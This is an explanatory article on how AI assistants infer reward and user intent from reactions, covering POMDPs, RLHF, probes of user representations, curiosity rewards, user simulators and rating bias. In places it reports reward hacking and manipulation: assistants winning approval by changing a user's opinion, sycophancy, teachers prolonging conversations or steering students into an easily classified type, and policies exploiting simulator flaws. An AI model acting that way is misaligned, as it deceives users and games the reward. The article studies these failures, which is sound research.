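# Inferring reward from a user's reactions when the user's state of mind is hidden

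## What does it mean to treat a person in conversation as part of the environment?

Inferring reward from user reactions means working out how well an AI assistant's answers serve its users from what they write and do next. The problem arises for chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that produce text. After a model's first training, developers adjust it so that its answers suit users. Much of this adjustment uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number for how well each attempt went, and shifts towards whatever brought higher numbers. Unlike a board game, a conversation has no score to supply that number, because what makes an answer good depends on thoughts and circumstances of the user that never appear in the conversation.

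A thermostat is enough to introduce most of the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training language models, describes one that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the *agent*, the part that decides, and the room is its *environment*. The temperature is the *state*, and turning the heater on or off is an *action*. The *reward* is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it settles on a policy that gets more reward.

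The environment can be a person instead of a room. A student pastes an essay into a chat window and asks for comments. The assistant praises the opening, makes two suggestions about structure and corrects a date. The student types "thanks, perfect" and closes the window. The agent is the language model, and its action is the whole reply. The policy is the model's tendency to write one reply rather than another, given the conversation so far. The student's messages are *observations*, the evidence that reaches the agent from outside. The student is the environment, or at least the part of it that matters here.

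Researchers count whatever an agent cannot set at will as part of its environment, even if the agent knows a lot about it. The assistant can choose any words, so its words belong to the agent. It cannot set how the student reads them, what she types next or whether the comments help her, so these belong to the environment. The calculation of the reward does too, since an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left.

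The assistant cannot sense the student's mind the way the thermostat senses temperature, so the usual model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which describes how an agent acts when it has to infer the state from observations. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.) *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the model's use in voice services such as call centres. At each turn, the world is in some state that the system cannot see. The system holds a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in, and uses it to pick an action. It then receives a reward, the hidden state changes, and the system gets a new observation that depends on the new state.

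Much of the uncertainty in those voice services came from mishearing. Speech recognisers got 15 to 30 percent of words wrong in places like cars and public spaces, so Young and colleagues treated the user's actual words as hidden, along with the user's goal and the dialogue history. Typing removes the recognition errors, but the user's goal is still hidden.

Work on language models still treats the user as part of the environment. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate software tools while talking to a simulated user, and they explicitly place both the tools and the user in the environment. Unlike a tool call, which has a fixed result, the same message to the user can draw different replies. *U-Fold* (2026) similarly divides the state into a database and a user, and includes the user's feedback in the observations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026),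 the assistant sees the latest message and the conversation history, but not the intent behind the message, which may have changed since the previous turn.

### What the assistant cannot see

Students in very different situations could type "thanks, perfect" in reply to an assistant's comments on an essay. One wants a better essay and another wants reassurance an hour before the deadline, and that *goal* determines which comments were worth making. The student's *beliefs* about the topic also matter, since she may hold the same mistaken view as the assistant. So does her *mood*, because relief and fatigue both shorten a reply. Her *ability to check* matters too. If she doesn't know when the treaty in her second paragraph was signed, she can't tell whether the assistant corrected the date or introduced an error. Her *lasting interests* are the hardest to infer from one exchange, because comments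 that rescue tonight's essay may teach her nothing about writing the next one.

*STALE* (2026), which concerns the memories that assistants keep about their users, defines *user state* as a "latent, evolving configuration of user-specific attributes" and treats each message as partial, noisy evidence of it. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which uses simulated users to train language models, describes the user's inner life in more detail. Its template has a stable part (long-term goal, beliefs, values, background constraints, stance toward the assistant) and a changing part (short-term intent, emotion and its cause, conflicting wants). The template also records whether the last answer dealt with the user's real concern or only with its surface.

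A user can deliberately type something other than what she thinks. *LifeSide* (2026), a test of AI companions, has its simulated user form a hidden thought first and then turn it into visible speech, with room for hesitation, masking and partial disclosure. This design reflects what researchers believe a realistic user requires, but it doesn't show how often real users mask their thoughts.

A *reaction* is whatever the user visibly does in response to an answer, and a reward is the number that training is designed to increase. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models them as separate quantities. In its model, the user passes through internal states as the text unfolds, such as amusement, frustration, or more or less confidence that the text is heading towards something coherent. The user's satisfaction *r* at a given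 moment depends on the text so far, what comes next and that internal state. The agent receives only feedback *o*, typically a yes or a no, which is random with a probability that depends on *r*, so a user can be fairly satisfied and still answer no.

Even *r* is only the student's satisfaction, which can differ from the *true reward*, meaning how well the answer in fact served her. Suppose the assistant's new date was wrong. The student is pleased and reacts warmly, but her essay is worse than before. The words "thanks, perfect" can therefore differ from her satisfaction, and her satisfaction can differ from the benefit to her, which is the quantity anyone would want to maximise. A simulation can avoid both problems by specifying the true reward directly. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* bases its reward on a comparison between the assistant's final answer and a target answer that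 follows from the hidden intent. This is possible because the researchers wrote the intent themselves, whereas nobody has such a target answer for a real student.

### Where a person stops resembling a room

Unlike a room, the student has aims, and she picks her words to further them. "Thanks, perfect" may be a verdict on the comments or just the politest way to end the exchange. Formal models account for this by giving the user a policy too. *U-Fold* has one that generates each follow-up question. Young and colleagues include a *user model*, the probability that a user with a given goal will say a given thing after a given message from the system. The assistant receives the user's words as an observation, like a sensor reading, but has to guess why the user chose them in order to interpret them.

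Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, the student also forms a view of the assistant and adjusts to it. The *Mind2Dialogue* template has entries for the user's current trust, what raised or lowered it, and what she plans to say next. The student may check this week's comments line by line if last week's contained a blunder, or stop checking if they were good. The same answer then draws a different reaction, partly because of the assistant's own record. She may also change her requests, such as by asking for harsh criticism once she has noticed that the assistant praises everything.

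The most consequential difference is that the agent acts on the same person whose interests define success. Someone outside the room chose 70°F, and heating the room does not change that target. An assistant can make a student more likely to say "thanks, perfect" by improving her essay, but also by lowering her expectations or convincing her that a weak essay is strong. Cai and colleagues note that an agent in their tasks may have to negotiate with the user "and even persuade" them, which is harmless enough when a program can verify the task's outcome. Comments on an essay have no such outcome, so an agent that learns from reactions alone gets the same credit whether it improves the essay or only changes the student's opinion of it. One response is the assistance game, which models the person as a partner whose goal the assistant does not know.

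### Learning about one user and learning from many

When people say that an assistant "learns" from its users, they may mean that its weights change or that it uses what has been said in the conversation, and these processes run on different time scales. A language model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to any given text. In an ordinary conversation the weights stay fixed, but each message and reply is added to the history on which the next reply depends. If the student mentions that the essay is for a scholarship panel, the assistant can adjust its next comments accordingly, but that information doesn't carry over to the next student's conversation. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) makes this kind of inference explicit in a system that keeps a belief about the user's state, revises it during the conversation, and chooses what to say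 partly to reduce its uncertainty. Stored notes about a user, the subject of *STALE*, extend the inference over several conversations and can also leave the weights unchanged.

In training, developers gather judgements on a large number of answers, use them to adjust the model's weights and release the altered model to everybody. Kausik and colleagues describe one such route, in which a company deploys a model, collects a batch of good-or-bad feedback from its users and retrains on it. Within the conversation, "thanks, perfect" is evidence about one student, but as a training signal it makes similar replies more likely for people who have never met her. She can correct a wrong guess about her goal in her next message, whereas a wrong reward changes the weights and no single user is in a position to notice. Young and colleagues observe that the two processes, tracking a belief and learning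 a policy from reward, are separable and that each is useful without the other.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known way to change the weights on the strength of human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at OpenAI to produce InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI then reused for ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From those rankings the researchers trained a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The numbers have a definite meaning:

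P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers score equally, each has an even chance of being preferred. If A scores 2 points higher, it is preferred about 88 percent of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

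This recipe barely treats the person as part of the environment. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a *bandit* environment, the term for problems with a single step. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. Lambert lists this among the main departures from ordinary reinforcement learning, since the answer has no influence on the next prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes a finer-grained view, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the state is the text so far. Each action changes that state in an entirely predictable way, by adding one token, and the state doesn't include a student who might read the answer and grow more trusting or give up. The student becomes part of the environment again when developers train over several turns, with real users or with simulated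 ones as Cai and colleagues do.

Two popular methods don't use the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and adjusts the language model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up.

The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers were *annotators*, people paid to judge replies to prompts mostly written by others. The student knows what she wanted but may be unable to check what she got, whereas an annotator works from instructions and has to guess what the student wanted. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer the intent behind each prompt and skip any that were too unclear, and they acknowledged that an annotator's reading could differ from what the user intended. The contractors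 agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, but that figure measures their consistency and would be no lower if they all misread the user in the same way.

Companies now also collect judgements from users, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers and asking which is better. Lambert notes that these judgements are sometimes used in training and sometimes only to compare models. It isn't settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separate judges may guard against *sycophancy*, an assistant's habit of agreeing with users or flattering them regardless of merit. But Lambert adds that using separate judges makes longer conversations impractical to label, because such conversations have to continue in real time.

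## How can an assistant estimate what a user wants but has not said?

An assistant cannot look up why a student pasted an essay into the chat window. It can, however, keep several explanations in play and move probability between them as she replies. The POMDP gives an exact rule for doing this. Young and colleagues write it as a list of eight parts, (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ, b₀), which have these meanings for the student and her essay:

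| Symbol | Meaning | In the essay example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every combination of goal, beliefs and mood that the student might have |
| A | the possible actions | every reply the assistant could write |
| T | the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a | how harsh comments might change her mood or her goal |
| R | the expected reward for action a in state s | how well a reply serves a student in that state |
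| O | the possible observations | everything she might type or do next |
| Z | the probability of observation o in the new state s′ after action a | how likely a student who wants reassurance is to type "Hm, ok" after criticism |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much a later benefit counts compared with an immediate one |
| b₀ | the initial belief state | what the assistant assumes before its first reply |

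After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, it replaces its old belief b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

For each new state s′, the sum uses the old belief to add up the probabilities of the ways the user could have reached s′ after the assistant's action. Multiplying by P(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to states that made the observation likely and less to the others. The constant η, which is 1 divided by the overall probability of the observation, rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

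The agent uses its belief to choose the next action. The highest value it can expect to reach from a belief b is

V*(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V*(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the agent considers possible, and the second term covers later rewards. Asking the user a question usually earns little immediate reward, but it can still be the best action because the answer leads to a belief b′ from which the assistant can choose better.

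### What "Hm, ok" reveals

Suppose the student writes only "can you look at this?" and the assistant considers three goals. She may want proofreading, a critique of her argument, or reassurance. The assistant replies with criticism of the argument, and she types "Hm, ok". With invented but plausible numbers, and a goal that stays the same from one turn to the next, the update looks like this:

| Goal | Prior belief | Probability of "Hm, ok" after criticism | Product | New belief |
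|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Critique | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The products add up to 0.40, so the last column is each product divided by 0.40. Half of critique's probability moves to reassurance. Proofreading stays where it was because its likelihood, 0.4, equals the average over all three goals. The assistant has learned something, but its best guess is still proofreading, with only an even chance of being right.

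The likelihoods also depend on what the assistant wrote. If it had praised the essay, a student who wanted reassurance would probably have sounded happier, so "Hm, ok" would have suggested that the student wanted critique instead. An assistant therefore can't assign each reaction one fixed meaning.

A clarifying question separates the goals better. The assistant could ask, "Should I fix the language, test the argument, or tell you whether it's ready to hand in?" Suppose that a student gives the answer matching her goal with probability 0.8 and each of the other answers with probability 0.1. Starting from the belief after "Hm, ok", the possible outcomes are:

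| Her answer | Chance of this answer | Proofreading | Critique | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix the language" | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| "Test the argument" | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| "Is it ready?" | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Averaged over the three answers, the assistant's best guess would now be right 80 percent of the time instead of 50. The reward determines whether that improvement justifies the extra turn. One tourist-information system that Young and colleagues describe received 20 points for a successful dialogue and lost a point per turn. On that scale, asking the question would gain 6 points on average and lose 1 for the extra turn.

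These figures assume that the student answers candidly, but someone who wants reassurance may be embarrassed to ask for it. If such a student says "test the argument" half the time and "is it ready?" only 40 percent of the time, the question becomes less informative, and the best guess is right about 72 percent of the time. After "test the argument", reassurance is now the most likely goal, with a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.35 for critique. The assistant can therefore draw different conclusions from the same answer, depending on its model of the user.

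### Dialogue systems before language models

Young and colleagues trace the first spoken dialogue systems based on POMDPs to Roy and colleagues in 2000 and Zhang and colleagues in 2001. Levin and Pieraccini had already applied reinforcement learning to dialogue, but they used a model in which the system observes the state, so it could not represent uncertainty about what the caller said.

Accounting for this uncertainty made the calculation enormous. In a moderately sized system, the states, actions and observations could each number more than 10 billion, so a computer couldn't list the transition probabilities, let alone find the best policy. Researchers made the problem smaller by dividing the state into the user's goal *g*, her last utterance *u* and the dialogue history *h*. This splits the single large update into four smaller models. The observation model gives the probability of the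 speech recogniser's output given what the user said. The user model predicts what she will say. The other two describe how her goal may change and what the system records of the dialogue.

Suppose a caller asks for Chinese food, and the speech recogniser's first guess is "cheap food" and its second is "Chinese food". If she repeats herself and "Chinese food" is among the guesses again, the probability that she wants Chinese food rises, even if that guess never ranks first. A conventional system that keeps only the top guess would discard this evidence.

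Even the three-part state was too large for exact solutions, so some systems tracked only the most probable goals and grouped the rest together. Others split the goal into "slots", such as type of food and part of town, and ignored most of the connections between slots. To choose an action, a typical system compressed its belief into 5 to 25 features, such as the probability of the leading goal.

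In simulated calls to the tourist-information system, a conventional program did as well as two belief-tracking ones when the speech recogniser made few errors. As errors became more common, both belief trackers outperformed it, and the one with a learned policy did best. POMDP systems also did better than a conventional one on a live bus-information line in Pittsburgh. This evidence mostly concerns uncertainty about what callers said, which is a narrower problem than uncertainty about what a student wants from an essay review.

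Learning a policy took around 100,000 dialogues, far more than real callers could supply. Researchers therefore built *user simulators*, programs that play the user. The earliest predicted the user's next move from the last few moves, which made it hard to keep the simulated user's behaviour consistent. Later ones gave the simulated user a goal to pursue. Young and colleagues warn that policies readily exploited any inconsistency in a simulator. A system could score very well with the simulator it had trained on and then do badly in field trials. One precaution was to test on a different simulator. By 2013, faster learning methods had made it possible to train a policy directly with people, although using their ratings as the reward has its own problems.

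### Looking for the user inside a language model

As a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. These have no labels such as "wants reassurance", and the model has no column of probabilities for the student's goals. But the activations may still contain information about the user, because it helps to predict text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that continuing a forum discussion means simulating the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and personality traits.

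Researchers look for information about the user in a model's activations with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the user's age group, from a weighted sum of the activations. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time when the researchers added a prompt asking the model about the user. The researchers also designed a dashboard to show users what the model appeared to infer about them.

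*What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication on another model in which the probe's readings resemble a prior and its update. The probe gives a probability of 0.94 that a neutral message comes from a man. This rises to 0.996 after "dad of three" and falls to 0.50 after "mum of three". On a log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the two phrases shift the reading by the same amount in opposite directions. But the shift corresponds to evidence of only about 16 to 1, and "mum" should be almost conclusive. If the reading is a belief, it starts out heavily tilted towards men and changes too little in response to evidence.

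A probe that accurately predicts a user's attribute may not be detecting a belief the model holds, because the answer may be obvious from the words in the conversation. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the same conversations using only counts of words and short strings of characters. These classifiers reached 98 percent accuracy for age, the same as the best probes, and 92 percent for gender, compared with the probes' 94. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute showed in the wording. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, which suggests that they had partly learned each model's writing style. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can't establish that the model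 represents its user, though it doesn't show that the representation is missing.

Changing a model's activations and observing the effect is a stronger test. The Chen group did this with several open models in a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and reported that the representation of the user had a causal role in every model tested. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) links such representations to changes in the answers. Mentioning Kwanzaa or writing "no cap" can shift a model's recommendations towards demographic stereotypes, and the shift is larger when an internal signal is stronger. Suppressing that signal reduced the stereotyping at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased it.

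What a user wants from the assistant matters more here than the user's age or education. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to score each user from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as seeking emotional support, information or validation. Human annotators scored a sample of the same messages. Their agreement with the models was moderate, about 0.72 for the largest models on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators were guessing too, since nobody asked the original writers what they had wanted.

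Cheng and colleagues then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. Adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations let them strengthen or weaken an assumption while the model wrote its answer. Strengthening "seeks emotional support" made answers more validating, and strengthening "seeks information" made them less so. Strengthening "seeks objectivity" unexpectedly made advice vaguer, perhaps because the models expressed fewer opinions. These directions influence answers, but Cheng and colleagues caution that they may capture related features of the language and don't establish a unique internal assumption.

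In the same study, for questions that implicitly sought validation, participants chose reassurance or comfort as the main aim 94 percent of the time when one person was asking another, but only 58 percent of the time when they imagined asking an AI. A model that has learned from human conversations could therefore have a poor prior and overestimate how often its users want comfort. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the task, because participants judged someone else's aim in the first case and imagined their own expectations in the second. But in a separate task that asked about the writer's intent in both cases, people still expected more information and practical help from AI.

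Some assistants keep an explicit record of the user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) concerns agents that build a user model from information retained across tasks and use it to guide later decisions. Such a record doesn't have to include probabilities, so it can contain a wrong guess about the user without showing how uncertain that guess was.

### Paying a model to find out

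Developers can also reward a model for learning about the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, model each user as having a hidden type that stays fixed throughout the conversation. A separate language model reads the conversation so far and gives a probability for each type, which serves as the belief state. After every turn, the assistant receives

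r = R + γφ(b′) − φ(b)

R is the ordinary reward, and φ scores the quality of the belief. In the simplest version, φ is the probability assigned to the user's true type, apart from a constant. Suppose the student in the earlier example wants reassurance and γ is 1. Her "Hm, ok" raises the probability of reassurance from 0.20 to 0.35, so the assistant earns 0.15. If she answers the clarifying question with "is it ready?", the probability rises to 0.81, and the assistant earns another 0.46.

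Wan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated teacher whose students had one of two learning styles. Another language model compared conversations from the curious teacher, which was trained with the bonus, and a teacher trained without it. It judged the curious teacher better adapted to the student in 75 percent of comparisons, but better in overall conversation quality in only 40 percent. Against the same teacher trained without the bonus, a version that scored the logarithm of the probability won 74 percent of comparisons for adaptation and 57.5 percent for quality.

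A theorem supports rewarding *changes* in φ, the score for how well the assistant estimates the user. In an endless process with discounting, these rewards don't alter which policy is best, because the gains and losses cancel out over time. But a real conversation ends, and when γ is 1 the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. The assistant therefore gets a bonus for finishing with a good estimate of the user, whether or not the estimate helped her. The simplest version's lower quality score is consistent with this bonus sometimes competing with teaching.

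Two other versions of the reward failed. When the researchers rewarded the level of accuracy at each turn instead of the improvement, the teacher prolonged conversations to collect more reward. When they rewarded certainty without checking it against the student's true type, the teacher steered students towards one learning style, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In one example, the teacher kept insisting on hands-on activities after a student said she preferred stories. An assistant can become more certain about a user either by learning what she is like or by pushing her to behave like someone it can classify easily.

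Researchers can check an estimate of a user's type only if they know the true type, as they do when they have assigned a learning style to a simulated student. Real students have no such label.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

User simulators are now central to training agents that use software tools while talking to a customer or colleague. Yao and colleagues introduced tau-bench, a well-known benchmark of this kind, in 2024, and Barres and colleagues introduced a successor in 2025. Cai and colleagues use a POMDP in which the simulated user is part of the environment and the hidden state consists of the tools, the user and the original request. They also warn that a simulated user may drift out of character, make up answers that the task doesn't support, or reveal something that the agent was supposed to find out by asking. In the last case, the agent can earn the full reward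 without learning to ask.

A system named EAU uses a second AI agent to read the training logs and repair the simulator, the tools or the reward while training continues. It can also replace some of the language model's replies with replies from fixed rules, which reveal a fact only under stated conditions. EAU improved overall scores by about 15 percent over the strongest competing approach, but the tasks used simulated users, so the gain may not carry over to real people.

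Language models told to play users tend to behave like assistants, writing clear, complete requests and cooperating readily. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users. The researchers trained a model on the users' side of about 344,000 real exchanges with ChatGPT. Given a user's broad intent and the conversation so far, it learned to predict what the user would type next and when the user would stop. On a measure of how varied the opening messages were, this model scored 94.6 percent, close to real users' 94.0 percent, while GPT-4o playing a user scored 74.4 percent.

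The choice of simulator changed how capable an assistant appeared. GPT-4o solved 74.6 percent of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4 percent when the purpose-built user model did. The lower figure is more credible because the purpose-built model matched real users on other measures. But a simulator could also lower the score just by being confusing, so only a comparison with people can show whether the figure is realistic.

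In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the user simulator they practised with. They then had 283 people talk to pairs of assistants and choose the one they preferred. The copy trained with a role-playing language model won 51 percent of comparisons against the untrained original, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. The copy trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58 percent. The first copy's reward had also risen during training, so its developers would have seen progress even though users did not. Young and colleagues had described the same failure in 2013.

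Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to the role-playing model's predictability. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, whereas the model responds similarly each time, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations. In an automated test on real user requests, giving the role-playing model personas, such as an impatient user, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A larger role-playing model brought no gain, but a larger version of the simulator trained on human messages did. The difference was greatest in tasks such as creative writing and editing, and insignificant in mathematics and coding, where there is usually a correct answer. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compares simulators with 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, also finds that user profiles make simulated messages more human-like.

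Training on real messages still leaves out what people keep to themselves. Naous et al. and Suh et al. both had a language model summarise a recorded conversation and treated the summary as the user's "hidden" intent. If the student wanted reassurance but asked only for comments on her structure, the summary would probably include only that request, and a simulator built from it would act as if comments on structure were all she wanted.

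## What do a user's replies, ratings and clicks reveal about an answer?

In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) wanted a voice service for finding restaurants in Cambridge to learn from real callers. When callers were simulated or were paid testers, developers knew the task, such as getting the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of the city, and could check whether the system had supplied the number. They can't check this for real callers, because they don't know what those callers want. They can ask callers whether the call succeeded, but earlier ratings of this kind had been so inconsistent that systems learned slowly and ended up with poor policies. Real callers may also hang up without rating anything.

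Assigned tasks were also flawed, because the testers didn't need a restaurant and departed from their instructions at least 20 percent of the time. When testers departed from them, a system could answer every question and still fail the check. To deal with this, the researchers had also asked testers whether they had succeeded, and had thrown away every dialogue in which the tester's answer didn't match the check's result.

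The reward for a whole dialogue followed the same scheme as in the tourist-information system:

R = 20 × success − N

Success is 1 if the system gave the caller everything she asked for about a suitable restaurant, and 0 otherwise. N is the number of turns.

Su and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the success term from the course of the dialogue, without knowing the goal. At each turn the network received the most likely type of the caller's utterance, the system's belief state, the system's action and the turn number. It learned from 18,000 simulated dialogues whose outcomes the researchers knew, and classified more than 93 percent of new simulated dialogues correctly.

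The researchers then trained two sets of policies with people, one rewarded by the network and the other using knowledge of the assigned task. In 600 further dialogues, testers gave the network-trained policies an average quality rating of 3.94 out of 5 and reported success 89.5 percent of the time, against 3.77 and 84.9 percent for the others. Given the margins of error, both gaps could be chance, so the result shows only that the network worked about as well as knowledge of the assigned task. Training with the network took 500 dialogues, while the other method needed about 850 because it discarded so many.

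These people were again paid testers, since the researchers had no service with real customers. The simulated callers had also stated all their requirements, so the network learned to detect whether a system delivered what the caller asked for, which can differ from what she wanted.

A learned reward can also fail outside the setting it came from. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) replaced the success term in the reward with a network's prediction of interaction quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The network was trained on 400 hand-rated calls to the Pittsburgh bus line. With simulated callers asking complicated questions about buses, a policy trained on predicted quality completed 97 percent of tasks, compared with 81 percent for one trained on actual success. In a preliminary test on restaurants, the policy trained on predicted quality completed 44 percent,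 and the one trained on actual success completed 99 percent.

### Sorting the reactions

Users of a chat assistant can rate an answer, comment on it in their next message, or just act, for example by copying it or leaving. A thumbs-up or "that's wrong" is *explicit feedback*, because the user means it as a judgement. Copying and leaving are *implicit feedback*, which developers read as a judgement although the user didn't mean it as one. (Some researchers use "implicit" for any comment that nobody asked for, including "great job".) Each of these reactions can have causes other than the answer's quality, and some users never react in that way.

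| Reaction | What else could cause it | Whose opinion is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | a strong mood, generous scoring, pleasure at being agreed with | users with a lukewarm opinion, and users who ignore such buttons |
| "Thanks, perfect" | politeness, relief, a wish to end the conversation | users who take the answer and go |
| "That's wrong" | the user's own mistake, or a wish she hadn't mentioned | users who can't spot the error or can fix it themselves |
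| Asking again in other words | an unclear first request, curiosity about another version | users who give up |
| Copying | a plan to check or rewrite the text elsewhere | users who only needed to read it |
| Leaving | success, boredom, an interruption | users who stay to ask about something else |
| Mouse and eye movements | the answer's length, the page layout, reading habits | phone users, who have no mouse, and anyone who keeps the camera off |

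### Why ratings can mislead about the average answer

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users give thumbs ratings. This small sample is biased, because people are more likely to rate an answer that delighted or annoyed them. A random sample of the same size would be good enough.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, examine what this does to estimates of quality. Suppose that 10,000 conversations produce 60 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, and that satisfied users never click thumbs-down or dissatisfied ones thumbs-up. A third of the ratings are positive. All of the following situations would produce exactly these counts:

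| Users who were satisfied | Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | Dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67% | 12% |
| 60% | 1% | 3% |
| 33% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The simple average is right only in the last row, where both groups are equally likely to click. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the other rows, because ten times as many conversations would multiply all the counts by ten and leave the average the same.

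Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic and estimate the response rates and quality within each one. They weight each topic by its share of all conversations, so a topic doesn't count for more because its users complain a lot. To test the method, they simulated users who rated some answers more readily than others, using a public set of answers with GPT-4 scores that they treated as the true quality. The simple average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about response rates missed by 22 to 33 points, while one with rough prior information about those rates missed by 4 to 13.

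They argue that an operator can get this information from the feedback channel itself, by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. But both are the same in every row of the table above. To choose between the rows, the operator has to learn something about the users who didn't click, for instance by asking a random sample of them.

Ratings can also be hard to interpret when everyone gives one. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users scored assistants and were also interviewed about them. Their scores were more lenient than their comments and only weakly correlated with them. A language model judged how positive the comments were, so its errors may explain some of the mismatch. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared participants' and experts' ratings of advice on abuse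 carried out through technology. Participants rated how confident they felt about following an answer and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and imperfect ones. Participants weren't asked whether the advice was correct, so they may still have noticed the flaws, but a developer with only these ratings could not have found the flawed answers.

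### What people write in the next message

Users comment on answers within the conversation much more often than they rate them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such comments in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 223 conversations and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased their request 37 times and asked for something missing from the answer 24 times. They pointed out an error 31 times, and explained it in 18 of those cases. They expressed approval only 9 times.

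The researchers explain this imbalance by noting that a correction helps the user get a better answer, whereas thanking a program achieves little. The proportion of praise is therefore a very poor measure of the proportion of good answers. Users don't reliably complain about bad answers either. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 cases of negative feedback.

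Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 34 came from WildChat, a collection that reflects everyday use of ChatGPT's underlying models, and the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them. The sample is small, and the definition of feedback is broad enough to include "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The other 75 conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so they can't show how common feedback is in general.

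Users may also praise a model for reasons that have little to do with being helped. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples they read, users praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every answer that drew praise would reward those answers too. The researchers found little support for the idea that users complain because refusals annoy them. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

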